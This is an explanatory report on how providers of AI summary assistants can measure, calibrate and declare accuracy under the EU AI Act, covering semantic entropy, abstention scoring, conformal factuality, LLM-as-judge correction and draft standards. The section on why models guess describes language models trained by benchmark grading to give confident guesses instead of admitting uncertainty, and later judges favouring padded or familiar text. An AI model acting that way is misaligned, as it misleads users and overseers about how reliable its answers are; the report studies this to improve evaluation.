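Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wordings. The models were small or are now old. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies into claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer them from scratch. A provider could do the same for each claim in a benefits summary, but this would take many extra runs per file.

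The method detects only errors that vary from run to run. If the assistant misreads a handwritten 6 as an 8 every time, all ten answers agree and the entropy is zero. Clustering also needs judgement. In one of the examples, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, which would be right for a question about a deadline but wrong for most others. An entropy of 0.50 also isn't a probability, so to display a percentage, the provider has to check on labelled examples how often answers with that entropy are right.

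### Why models guess instead of abstaining

An assistant can also express doubt by declining to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, explain why models do this too rarely.

Part of the explanation is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't seen often enough. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Pretrained models are often well calibrated, as GPT-4 was on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good answers. A model can therefore be well calibrated and still often produce falsehoods.

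Grading also encourages models to guess. Let p be the chance that the model's best answer is right. If a right answer scores 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, answering scores p on average and abstaining scores 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is better than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give no credit for abstaining. Developers who tune their models to do well on these tests are, in effect, training them to guess.

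Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t in the instructions and charge t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then beats abstaining only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by 1−t gives p(1−t) > (1−p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 0.9. If the assistant is 60% sure of the date an applicant moved, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points at t = 0.5, but 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points at t = 0.75, so it should abstain at that threshold.

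*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, calls tests of this kind "open rubric" evaluations. Others have since tested a version of the rule that gives t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The decision is the same, since answering is worth p points on average and abstaining is worth t.

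#### Objections

Some tests, such as AA-Omniscience, already penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests do not, and that a model that expresses uncertainty will continue to score worse on the benchmarks that fill the leaderboards. They want those benchmarks, including programming tests, to penalise wrong answers too.

They agree that the right penalty depends on the use, but argue that even an arbitrary threshold is fair if the instructions state it. Choosing a penalty is less of a problem for an accuracy declaration than for a general benchmark, because the intended purpose is fixed. The provider and a few benefits offices could agree on how many unanswered questions they would accept to avoid one wrong answer.

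Better models will not remove the need for calibrated confidence. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says accuracy will never reach 100% because some real questions have no available answer. A model with a search tool also still gains by guessing when the search fails.

The proposal is weakest on free text. It treats a response with any falsehood as an error, though it concedes that counting degrees of error would be more natural. An assistant that is unsure about one claim in a 20-claim summary should leave that claim out or flag it rather than refuse to write the summary, but a rule with only "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" can't account for either choice.

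So far, models mostly don't follow a stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of t = 0.75. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. They barely used the threshold even when the prompt supplied the probability that their answer was right. They were therefore responding to the wording of the instruction, and a provider that declared the 91% as evidence of caution would be misleading its customers.

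Larger models do somewhat better. In the *Nature* paper's test, as Moon reports it, four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all of them scored worse than a model that never answers. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that raising the stated penalty barely changed how often models answered. Their verbal confidence was still informative, and abstaining whenever it was too low would have avoided large losses.

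That suggests leaving the decision to ordinary software, which compares the confidence with the threshold and withholds the answer if it is too low. When Moon also tried this, it beat the models' own decisions at t = 0.5. But when it was calibrated on one set of trivia questions and used on another, it did worse at t = 0.75 than simply offering "I abstain" as an option. Models can also be trained to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models. These results don't refute Kalai's argument about incentives, because developers trained these models mainly under the old grading.

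### An error rate and its coverage

However the assistant decides when to abstain, it trades off errors against coverage, the share of questions it answers. To plot this trade-off, an evaluator sorts the answers by confidence and calculates the error rate among the most confident 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%.

| Questions answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| the 500 most confident | 5 | 50% | 1% |
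| the 800 most confident | 20 | 80% | 2.5% |
| all | 100 | 100% | 10% |

All three error rates belong to the same assistant. A provider that declares "1% errors" without the coverage omits that the assistant hands half the questions back to the official. Gemini 4 Argon's low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience similarly came with fewer answers.

Moon gives a formula for choosing a point on the curve. When abstaining earns t, the gain over never answering is coverage × (accuracy − t). At t = 0.9, the gain is 0.045 for the 500 questions, 0.060 for the 800 and zero for all 1,000, so the office should have the assistant answer 800. An office with t = 0.97 would do better with 500. If the provider declares the whole curve, each office can pick its own point.

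If the confidences are uninformative, the curve is flat, because the answers that the assistant withholds are as accurate as the ones it gives. Coverage may also be uneven, which the total of 80% does not show. If most of the 200 withheld answers concern applicants with foreign documents, the officials who handle those files get little help from the assistant.

### Removing doubtful claims from a summary

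For text with many claims, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, developed a method that deletes doubtful claims and bounds the chance that a false one remains. It adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a cut-off on past cases so that it will hold for new ones at a chosen rate. With 99 past files and a target of 90%, the provider would proceed like this:

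1. Run the assistant on the 99 files, split each summary into claims, and have people mark each claim true or false.
2. Score every claim. The best practical score in the paper was how often the claim recurred when GPT-4 answered the same prompt five more times.
3. For each file, find the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim. If the false claims score 0.3 and 0.6, the cut-off is just above 0.6, and any true claims below it go too.
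4. Put the 99 cut-offs in ascending order and take the 90th. In general, for n files and a permitted failure rate α, take number (n+1)(1−α), rounded up.
5. For each new file, delete the claims that score below this cut-off and join the rest into a summary.

The guarantee is that a new summary has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claim. If the new file is the same kind of file as the 99 others, the cut-off it would have needed is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It has a 90% chance of falling in one of the first 90 places, in which case the chosen cut-off is high enough. The argument doesn't depend on how good the scores are or how the language model works.

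It does depend on the files being exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 files is equally probable. Random draws from one population satisfy this, but files from a different office or a later year may not.

In tests with GPT-4, the method raised the share of biographies without a false claim from under a third to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. For answers to questions that people had typed into Google, the share rose from 78% to 93%, and the method removed about a quarter of the claims. Some outputs lost nearly everything, including one athlete's biography that was reduced to a suggestion to use a search engine.

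#### What the guarantee leaves out

An empty summary contains no false claims, so it satisfies the guarantee. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) describe an answer about the shingles vaccine that a 90% guarantee reduced to almost nothing. Their alternative lets the guarantee vary between answers so that most of the text is kept. For the vaccine answer, the guarantee dropped to 63% and nearly all the text remained. An official might prefer a full summary with a 63% guarantee to a nearly empty one with 90%. They also improved the scores, which raised the average share of claims kept at the 90% level from 24% to 39%. Work on better scores and cut-offs continues, for example in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) and *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations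 by Large Language Models* (2026).

Deletion shortens the summary, but a worse side effect for the benefits office is that the official can't see what was left out. If the assistant is unsure about a disability certificate, for example, the method removes the claim about it. Flagging the claim seems safer than deleting it, although the guarantee then covers only the unflagged text.

The 90% is also an average over files. If nine files in ten are typed and one is handwritten, summaries could be free of false claims for 95% of the typed files and only 45% of the handwritten ones, and the 90% guarantee would still hold. Cherian and colleagues found a similar gap in biographies, where the filtered text was less reliable for people who probably appear less often in training data. Their method can provide guarantees for groups named in advance, if the provider has labelled files from each group.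 Mohri and Hashimoto note that a cut-off chosen from one small set of files may, by chance, give a rate below the target. In their tests with calibration sets of 25, the true rate varied around the target with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

The guarantee can fail when the data change. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set the cut-off on claims that GPT-4 had written and applied it to text from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of outputs without false claims could then fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Replacing the model inside the summary assistant would create the same mismatch, so the provider would need newly labelled files after each update. Chen, Chen and colleagues also replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and factuality dropped sharply. Including enough of these false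 claims in the calibration data restored the guarantee but left many more outputs empty.

They also found that small models trained to judge whether a document supports a claim scored claims as well as large language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation. Using these small models should make the method cheaper to run.

### What a provider could declare

An ECE or a Brier score would mean little to a benefits office. A table of confidence levels would be more useful, such as this invented one for typed files and version 3.2 of the assistant:

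| Mark | Share of claims | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| none | 85% | 99% |
| "check" | 15% | 80% |

An office can work out from this that overall accuracy is about 96%, and that officials who check only the marked claims will find 78% of the false ones (3.00 of every 3.85). A 20-claim summary has about 17 unmarked claims, so if errors are independent, about 16% of summaries will contain at least one unmarked false claim. An auditor could test every number in the table by labelling a new sample of claims.

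Providers could also state a conformal guarantee in the instructions, along with the share of claims that survive and the files used for calibration. They may be tempted to omit those details because the guarantee looks precise. "No false claims in 90% of summaries" sounds like a promise about each summary, but the guarantee holds only on average, over files like those used for calibration. Accuracy figures also depend on how closely future files resemble past ones.

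### Whether users act on the confidence

This assumes that officials will check what the assistant marks as doubtful, and there is some evidence that people do. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which phrases like "I'm not sure" made users more likely to verify an answer, and doubts expressed in the first person reduced their reliance on wrong answers. Stating confidence as a number can also help. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites work from before language models in which percentages improved people's performance, and notes that people differ widely over what "very confident" means.

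But people may change how much they trust a system without getting better at spotting its errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which users accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, yet made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. In another study, hedged wording made users less likely to accept answers in general but did not improve accuracy. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people also rely too much on a badly calibrated system when it overstates its confidence.

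How uncertainty is displayed also matters. In the *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) experiment, marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more, but apparently didn't make them better at finding its mistakes. Showing uncertainty for the relations between statements led people to click fewer links and search the web less. They seem to have relied on the display instead of checking.

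Unlike many of these participants, benefits officials have the applicant's file and can check a marked claim in about a minute. But they may also stop reading the unmarked claims, which include the consistent misreadings. A provider can test this by giving officials summaries with known errors, with and without the marks, and counting how many errors they catch.

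## How far does a test result carry over to real use?

Suppose the provider tests version 3.2 of the summary assistant on 1,000 files, and checkers find a serious error in 20 of the summaries. The provider declares an error rate of 2%. A benefits office that buys the assistant might see a different rate because the test files happened to be unusually easy or hard, the checkers made mistakes, the office's files are of a different kind, or the assistant has changed since the test.

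### Sampling

Another 1,000 files from the same offices might have produced 14 errors, or 27. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. For an observed share p in n outputs, a common version is Wilson's:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 20 errors in 1,000 files, this gives a range of about 1.3% to 3.1%. An office that handles 10,000 files a year should therefore plan for roughly 130 to 310 serious errors. Halving the width of the range would take a sample of about 4,000 files, because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

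A system that makes no errors in a test may still have a true error rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so zero errors in 1,000 summaries supports only the claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.3%. The health AI company Pieces Technologies once advertised a severe hallucination rate of "fewer than 1 in 100,000". Supporting that claim to the same standard would require checking about 300,000 outputs and finding no severe hallucinations. At ten minutes per output, that is 50,000 hours of reading, or about 30 years for one full-time checker. If the checker found one, the number of outputs required would rise to about 474,000.

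These calculations assume that the outputs are independent, but often they aren't. Suppose the provider checks 1,000 claims from only 50 summaries. If the assistant misreads one applicant's handwriting, several claims in that summary will be wrong, so the 1,000 claims carry less information than claims from 1,000 separate files. The standard adjustment divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per summary and ρ is the correlation between two claims from the same summary. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.2, the 1,000 claims carry about as much information as 208 independent claims. If 2% of them are wrong, the interval is now 0.8% to 4.9%.

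#### Repeated runs

Running the assistant several times on each file also changes the interval, but by how much depends on what the provider wants to estimate. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published as NIST AI 800-3, build their analysis on the distinction between benchmark accuracy (on the test's own questions) and generalized accuracy (on all similar ones). If σ²_B is the variance between files and σ²_W is the variance between runs on the same file, then with n files and k runs each, the variance of the average score is

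$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{nk}$$

for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the first term disappears, because the files are fixed and only the runs vary.

Suppose the assistant always succeeds on 60% of files and succeeds half the time on the other 40%, for an average of 80%. With 200 test files, the margins of error in percentage points are:

| Runs per file | Accuracy on these 200 files | Accuracy on all files of this kind |
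|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.4 | ±5.5 |
| 10 | ±1.4 | ±3.7 |
| unlimited | 0 | ±3.4 |

A deployer needs the figures in the right-hand column, where extra runs soon stop narrowing the margin. A provider that treated 10 runs on 200 files as 2,000 separate files would report a margin of about ±1.8, half the correct one. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population of questions, so a model can score higher on a benchmark without good evidence that it is better in general.

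Keller and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability, using results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks. It gave narrower intervals than plain averages but required more assumptions about the questions. It also separated variance between questions from variance between runs of the same question. A set of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, but results varied more between questions for word problems about small tables, and more between runs for judging whether arguments are valid. A tester with money left over would do better to write new questions for the table task, but could learn a fair amount by rerunning existing questions for the argument task.

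### Grading

Few providers will pay people to read even 10,000 summaries, so LLM judges do much of the checking, using the file and a list of criteria.

Recent judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that serve a group of people, GPT-5.6 Sol matched the majority verdict of three annotators on 89.3% of judgements, while pairs of annotators agreed on 89.8%. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a judge found 93% of the hallucinations that people had labelled in answers about code, and 89% of its hallucination verdicts were right. On summarisation, which is closer to the benefits office's task, the best judge in *Averaging Bias* (2026) agreed with a human annotator on about 86–90% of sentences.

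When only 2% of summaries contain an error, a judge that passes every summary agrees with the truth 98% of the time, so 90% agreement doesn't show that a judge can detect errors. The provider needs to measure separately how many errors the judge catches and how many error-free summaries it flags.

#### Correcting the judge's count

Suppose a judge catches 80% of faulty summaries and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. It flags 80 summaries out of 1,000, an apparent error rate of 8%. The true rate is 4%, as the full breakdown shows:

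| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty summaries | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Sound summaries | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The provider sees only the bottom row. To recover the 4%, it subtracts the false-flag rate f from the apparent rate and divides by the difference between the catch rate d and f:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{apparent rate} - f}{d - f} = \frac{0.08 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} = 0.04$$

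This is an old correction for imperfect medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges. The paper also shows that uncorrected scores are too low for good systems and too high for bad ones. With this judge, the bias changes direction at a true error rate of 20%. A provider with a good assistant therefore has a reason to apply the correction, while one whose assistant fails a third of the time would look better without it.

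The corrected figure depends heavily on f. If the judge flags 4% of sound summaries, the true rate is 5.3%, and if it flags 6%, the true rate is 2.7%. Measuring f to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 summaries that people have confirmed are sound.

With that many human checks available, the provider might do better to skip the judge and count errors directly. Lee and colleagues worked out when a fixed number of human checks is better used to calibrate a judge than to count errors directly. The judge helps most when the system is right about half the time. For a system with a 4% error rate, their condition requires a judge that is right about 97% of the time on both sound and faulty outputs, and for a 1% error rate, about 99%. Roughly, the judge has to make fewer mistakes than the system. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers,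 and none met the condition, although one did on an easier benchmark.

A weaker judge can still add information to the human checks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a method that starts from the rate people found in a small sample, then adjusts it by the difference between the judge's results on the full test and on the sample. The less closely the judge's verdicts follow the people's, the less weight the adjustment gets.

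#### Biases that the correction misses

The correction assumes that the judge makes the same errors whatever it is judging, but there is considerable evidence against this. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) asked five models to judge pairs of answers that deserved a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for one kind of answer minus the share for the other. Position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first, was at most 0.04, although it had been a major concern for earlier researchers. The preference for formatted text over plain prose with the same content ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two human annotators chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on a sample of these pairs, compared with 73–97% for four of the judges. Llama 3.3 and both Gemini models preferred padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred concise ones.

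These judges are no longer the newest, and they compared pairs instead of grading one summary at a time. Still, a provider that adds headings and bullet points to its summaries should check that any improvement in the judge's score also appears when people review the summaries. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that later work traced judges' preference for their own text partly to the text's familiarity, not only to a shared model family. Switching to another company's judge might therefore not remove the preference.

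Adding a second LLM judge helps less than one would hope, because the two can make the same errors. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu et al., 2026) collected riddles from 62 communities and had native speakers and two LLM judges grade the answers. Each judge agreed with the native speakers about as well as the speakers agreed with each other, but the two judges shared about two thirds of their errors. Each rejected 25–29% of the valid answers that differed from the reference answer. They were also too lenient with the strongest models, and both accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that the speakers had rejected. Judges can also err in opposite directions. In *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language benchmark, one judge was too harsh in 64% of its errors, while another was too lenient in 77% of its errors.

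Fiedler shows that this can reverse a comparison between models. He measured judges by J, the catch rate minus the false-flag rate, so a useless judge scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The judge in the worked example scores 0.75. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. When he used one calibration for both models, the corrected result ranked them in the wrong order, and its interval excluded the correct order. Similarly, a provider that updates its assistant's model but keeps the old calibration could announce an improvement when accuracy had fallen. The provider therefore needs some new human checks after every such update.

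#### Errors in the human checks

The calculations so far have treated human verdicts as the truth. Cecil and Freedman (2026) give a strong reason to doubt this in *Beyond Majority Vote*. They asked medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers to mark errors in chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Medical experts and fact-checkers then reviewed the disputed passages, including those that only GPT-5 had flagged.

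Individual annotators caught about 20% of the errors in the resulting reference set. GPT-5 caught 71% by the medical experts' standard and 80% by the fact-checkers', and 90% of its flags were correct. These figures somewhat overstate its performance, because its own flags helped decide which passages the reviewers saw. But fresh runs, whose flags nobody had reviewed, still caught far more errors than a single annotator.

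Before the review, GPT-5 had looked like a very poor judge. The annotators had unanimously marked only six passages as wrong, and only 2% of GPT-5's flags matched those verdicts. A provider that calibrated its judge against one quick human pass would likewise mistake most of the judge's flags for false alarms, adjust for them, and declare an error rate that was far too low.

Careful review also leaves some cases unresolved. Two medical experts reviewing the same passage disagreed in 19% of cases, and pairs of fact-checkers disagreed in 33%. These were disputed passages, so disagreement on ordinary text is probably lower.

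### Test files and real files

Even a large, perfectly graded test may measure the wrong thing, which is the problem of construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al.), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found a weakness in nearly every one.

- 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested.
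- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 41% used at least some invented ones.
- At least 27% relied to some extent on convenience sampling, meaning that the makers used material they could easily get. Only 17% drew any of their items at random.
- 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

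The review covers papers up to 2024 and leaves out tests that companies released without a conference paper. Its reviewers also had to make judgement calls, and they agreed only moderately on a sample that was double-checked. But the weaknesses it found are common enough that a provider shouldn't assume a well-known benchmark is a valid test of what it declares.

Convenience sampling can limit how far a test result carries over to real use, and the problem is easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score does not predict how it will do on larger numbers. Similarly, a provider might test its assistant on files that one cooperative office had already digitised. The provider would learn little about how the assistant performs at offices that still scan handwritten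 letters.

Validity can be tested too. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes two criteria from psychology. Results from tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and the correlations should distinguish different abilities (discriminant validity). For the benefits office, a more direct check would be whether the summaries that score well in the test are the ones officials later leave uncorrected. If they are not, the declared figure measures something officials don't care about.

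#### Contamination

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. The model may then recall the answers instead of working them out. Bean and colleagues cite a case in which models did significantly worse on newly written school mathematics problems than on similar problems from the GSM8K test. Contamination can happen even when developers act in good faith, because popular test questions appear in many places online.

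Evaluators usually protect a test by keeping its questions secret. In July 2026 NIST announced AITE, an evaluation programme that tests models on datasets their developers cannot access (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*).

Applicants' files are private, so a benefits test is unlikely to leak into training data. But reusing the same test can inflate a provider's score in a similar way. Suppose the provider tries 20 different prompts on the same 100 files, and each prompt has a true success rate of 95%. If their errors are independent, there is about a 92% chance that at least one prompt scores 98% or higher. Declaring that score would overstate the prompt's true success rate. To avoid this, the provider can choose the prompt on one set of files and measure its accuracy on another.

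#### An audit of news answers

A field audit puts real questions to the product the public uses. The largest one on news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages. The October 2025 edition was still the one in use in July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cited it.

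The journalists found a significant issue in 45% of the answers. This figure includes sourcing problems, such as missing sources, which affected 31% of answers, so it is not an ordinary error rate. The figure closest to a measure of accuracy is the 20% of answers with major accuracy issues, such as invented details or outdated information (EBU press release, 2025). Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

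Two months later, OpenAI's own test of GPT-5.2 found a major error in 5.8% of responses. Both figures could be correct, because the tests used different questions and graders. OpenAI's prompts resembled ordinary ChatGPT use, while the broadcasters asked about recent events, which are hard for any model whose training ended months earlier. OpenAI used a language model to grade the responses, while the broadcasters used journalists, who knew the subject well but whose employers compete with AI assistants for readers.

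The audit also has a sampling problem. It collected around 3,000 answers but used only 30 core questions, according to the conference organiser Radiodays Europe. If all the answers were to core questions and the correlation between answers to the same question were 0.1, the 3,000 answers would give only as much precision as about 275 independent ones. The margin of error around the 45% would then be about 6 percentage points instead of 2.

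A different set of questions can also produce a much more favorable result. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Their questions were about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. A company selling a news assistant and a critic could therefore both quote test results accurately, the company from this test and the critic from the EBU's.

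Researchers at Princeton University, who tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, also cite a growing number of field reports of AI agents doing worse in deployment than on benchmarks. They call accuracy "necessary but insufficient" as a goal for evaluation, because a system also has to be reliable.

To audit the summary assistant in the field, the provider would draw files at random from several working offices and have experienced officials check the summaries. It would have to include offices that did not volunteer, or it would again measure accuracy only in cooperative offices.

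### Changes after the test

A product can keep its name while almost everything behind it changes. When the EBU and BBC compared the BBC's results from the two rounds of their research, less than a year apart, the share of answers with significant issues had fallen from 51% to 37%. Anyone still relying on the first figure for these products was using an outdated one.

Changes to settings can affect accuracy, as updates can. In the riddle test by Nguyen and colleagues, turning on extended thinking raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by 6.3 percentage points, and high reasoning effort added 5.0 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If a provider measured its assistant at high effort and later lowered the setting to save money, accuracy could fall by a similar amount, and the office would see no difference except perhaps faster replies.

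Giving a model search tools can make it less accurate. Web search lowered GPT-5.5's score on the riddles by 11.8 points. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that search strengthens familiar associations. One riddle asked for the "home of the Lunatic Express", a nickname for the Uganda Railway. Several models answered with the railway, but the right answer was the Railway Museum in Nairobi. Riddles are designed to mislead, so this does not mean that search would harm a benefits assistant. But a provider that adds a search tool should test the system again, because its configuration has changed.

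The system prompt, the provider's standing instructions to the model, can have an even larger effect, as the abstention instruction did in Moon's experiments. A provider might change such an instruction without thinking of the change as a new version.

Accuracy can also fall when nobody changes the assistant. If the rent limits rise in January but the handbook the assistant searches still lists the old ones, it will start giving wrong advice about the limits.

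Detecting a decline in accuracy takes a fairly large test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%, the provider must check about 1,140 summaries before the change and as many after it. Using the same files both times can reduce this number, since differences between files then matter less. With only 100 summaries in each test, the provider would usually miss such a rise.

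The wording of a declaration therefore matters. A provider can state the configuration it tested and the date of the handbook, and promise to retest if the configuration or the handbook changes. It can only keep that promise if it knows about the changes, so a provider that rents its model from another company should insist on a fixed version, or at least on notice before an update.

### What testing cannot reach

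A provider with enough money can make the sampling error very small, except for claims about rates as low as 1 in 100,000. It can have several experts check each summary, which would catch most errors a single reader misses, though the experts will still disagree about some passages. It can also pay for random samples from ordinary offices and retest after every change it makes, but it cannot sample files that do not exist yet.

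Suppose 5% of next year's files are unlike anything in the test, perhaps because parliament has created a new kind of housing benefit. If the assistant still gets 98% of the other files right, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 93.1%, if it gets every unfamiliar file wrong, to 98.1%, if it gets them all right. Testing another 100,000 old files would not narrow this range.

Once the new files start to arrive, a small number of checks can greatly narrow the range of possible overall error rates. If officials check the first 60 summaries of the new kind and find no serious errors, the 3/n rule puts the error rate for such files below about 5%. The overall error rate is then at most about 2.2%, down from a possible 6.9% before the checks. But somebody has to notice that the files are new, and by then the provider has already published its declaration.

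## What do the draft standards ask providers to measure and report?

The AI Act doesn't specify how many files the provider of the summary assistant should test, who should check the summaries, or how many errors are acceptable. The legislators left these details to harmonised standards. At the start of December 2026, the European standard on accuracy was still a project without a public draft, so for now the provider has to infer the details from documents on related subjects.

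### What a harmonised standard does in law

Suppose an authority doubts that the assistant is accurate enough for a benefits office. If the provider has followed a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, the authority must treat the assistant as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers, unless the authority can show otherwise. This is called a presumption of conformity, and the European Commission describes it as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities. Without such a standard, the provider has to show with its own evidence that the assistant meets the requirements.

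Each cited standard has an annex that maps the standard's clauses to the Act's requirements, and a provider gets no presumption of conformity for a requirement the standard doesn't cover. A draft gives no presumption, and a finished standard gives one only after the Commission has reviewed it and published its reference. Providers may ignore the standards and prove compliance in another way. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that providers who follow a standard remain fully responsible for meeting the law itself.

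They trace the vagueness of "appropriate" accuracy to the EU's general scheme for product law, the New Legislative Framework. Legislators state the result a product must achieve, and standards bodies work out the technical details, so the law doesn't go out of date whenever the technology changes. This has worked for many traditional products, such as lifts and machinery. But the scheme also requires legal wording precise enough for an authority to assess a product when no standard exists. An inspector can see whether a lift door closes on people, but "an appropriate level of accuracy" gives her much less to go on when assessing an AI-generated case summary.

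Besides standards, the Act requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. In April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing such benchmarks.

### An accuracy standard with a new number

Work on the draft European standard prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness", began in May 2025, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. It was the second part of a series whose first part covered logging, transparency and human oversight. By February 2026 the working group had revised Part 2 and gone through the last requests for changes, and was about to send its final version to the Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). Public enquiry, in which national standards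 bodies comment and vote, was to follow.

The series had changed by July, when Luxembourg's official list, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), had logging as Part 1, transparency as Part 2, human oversight as Part 3 and no part on accuracy. On 4 August DIN opened a project for Part 4, "Accuracy", but it lists no draft. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives the scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for accuracy, mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market. Because the standard has to cover every sector, it is unlikely to set an error rate for benefit summaries.

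Older references now lead to the wrong document. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues name Part 2 as the future accuracy standard, and so does a December 2025 guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025). One of DIN's own pages still has the title "Accuracy and robustness" above a summary about transparency. A provider that orders the January 2027 draft of Part 2 by its title will probably receive a text on transparency. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, also describes the draft that way in *Transparency requirements for high-risk AI systems* (2026).

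That text may still matter for accuracy declarations, because Article 13, which covers transparency, requires providers to state accuracy in the instructions for use. A provider might therefore use Part 4 to measure the assistant's accuracy and Part 2 to work out how to present the result to a benefits office.

The requirements for the uses in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months after DIN opened the Part 4 project. The last stages of standardisation can go quickly. The enquiry on the quality management standard closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour, yet the Luxembourg list showed the standard as published by July. The accuracy working group also had a finished text in February, which it can presumably reuse. But Part 4 still has to get through an enquiry, and the Commission then has to review it. Even if all this goes well, providers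 may have only a few months to test their systems against the final version.

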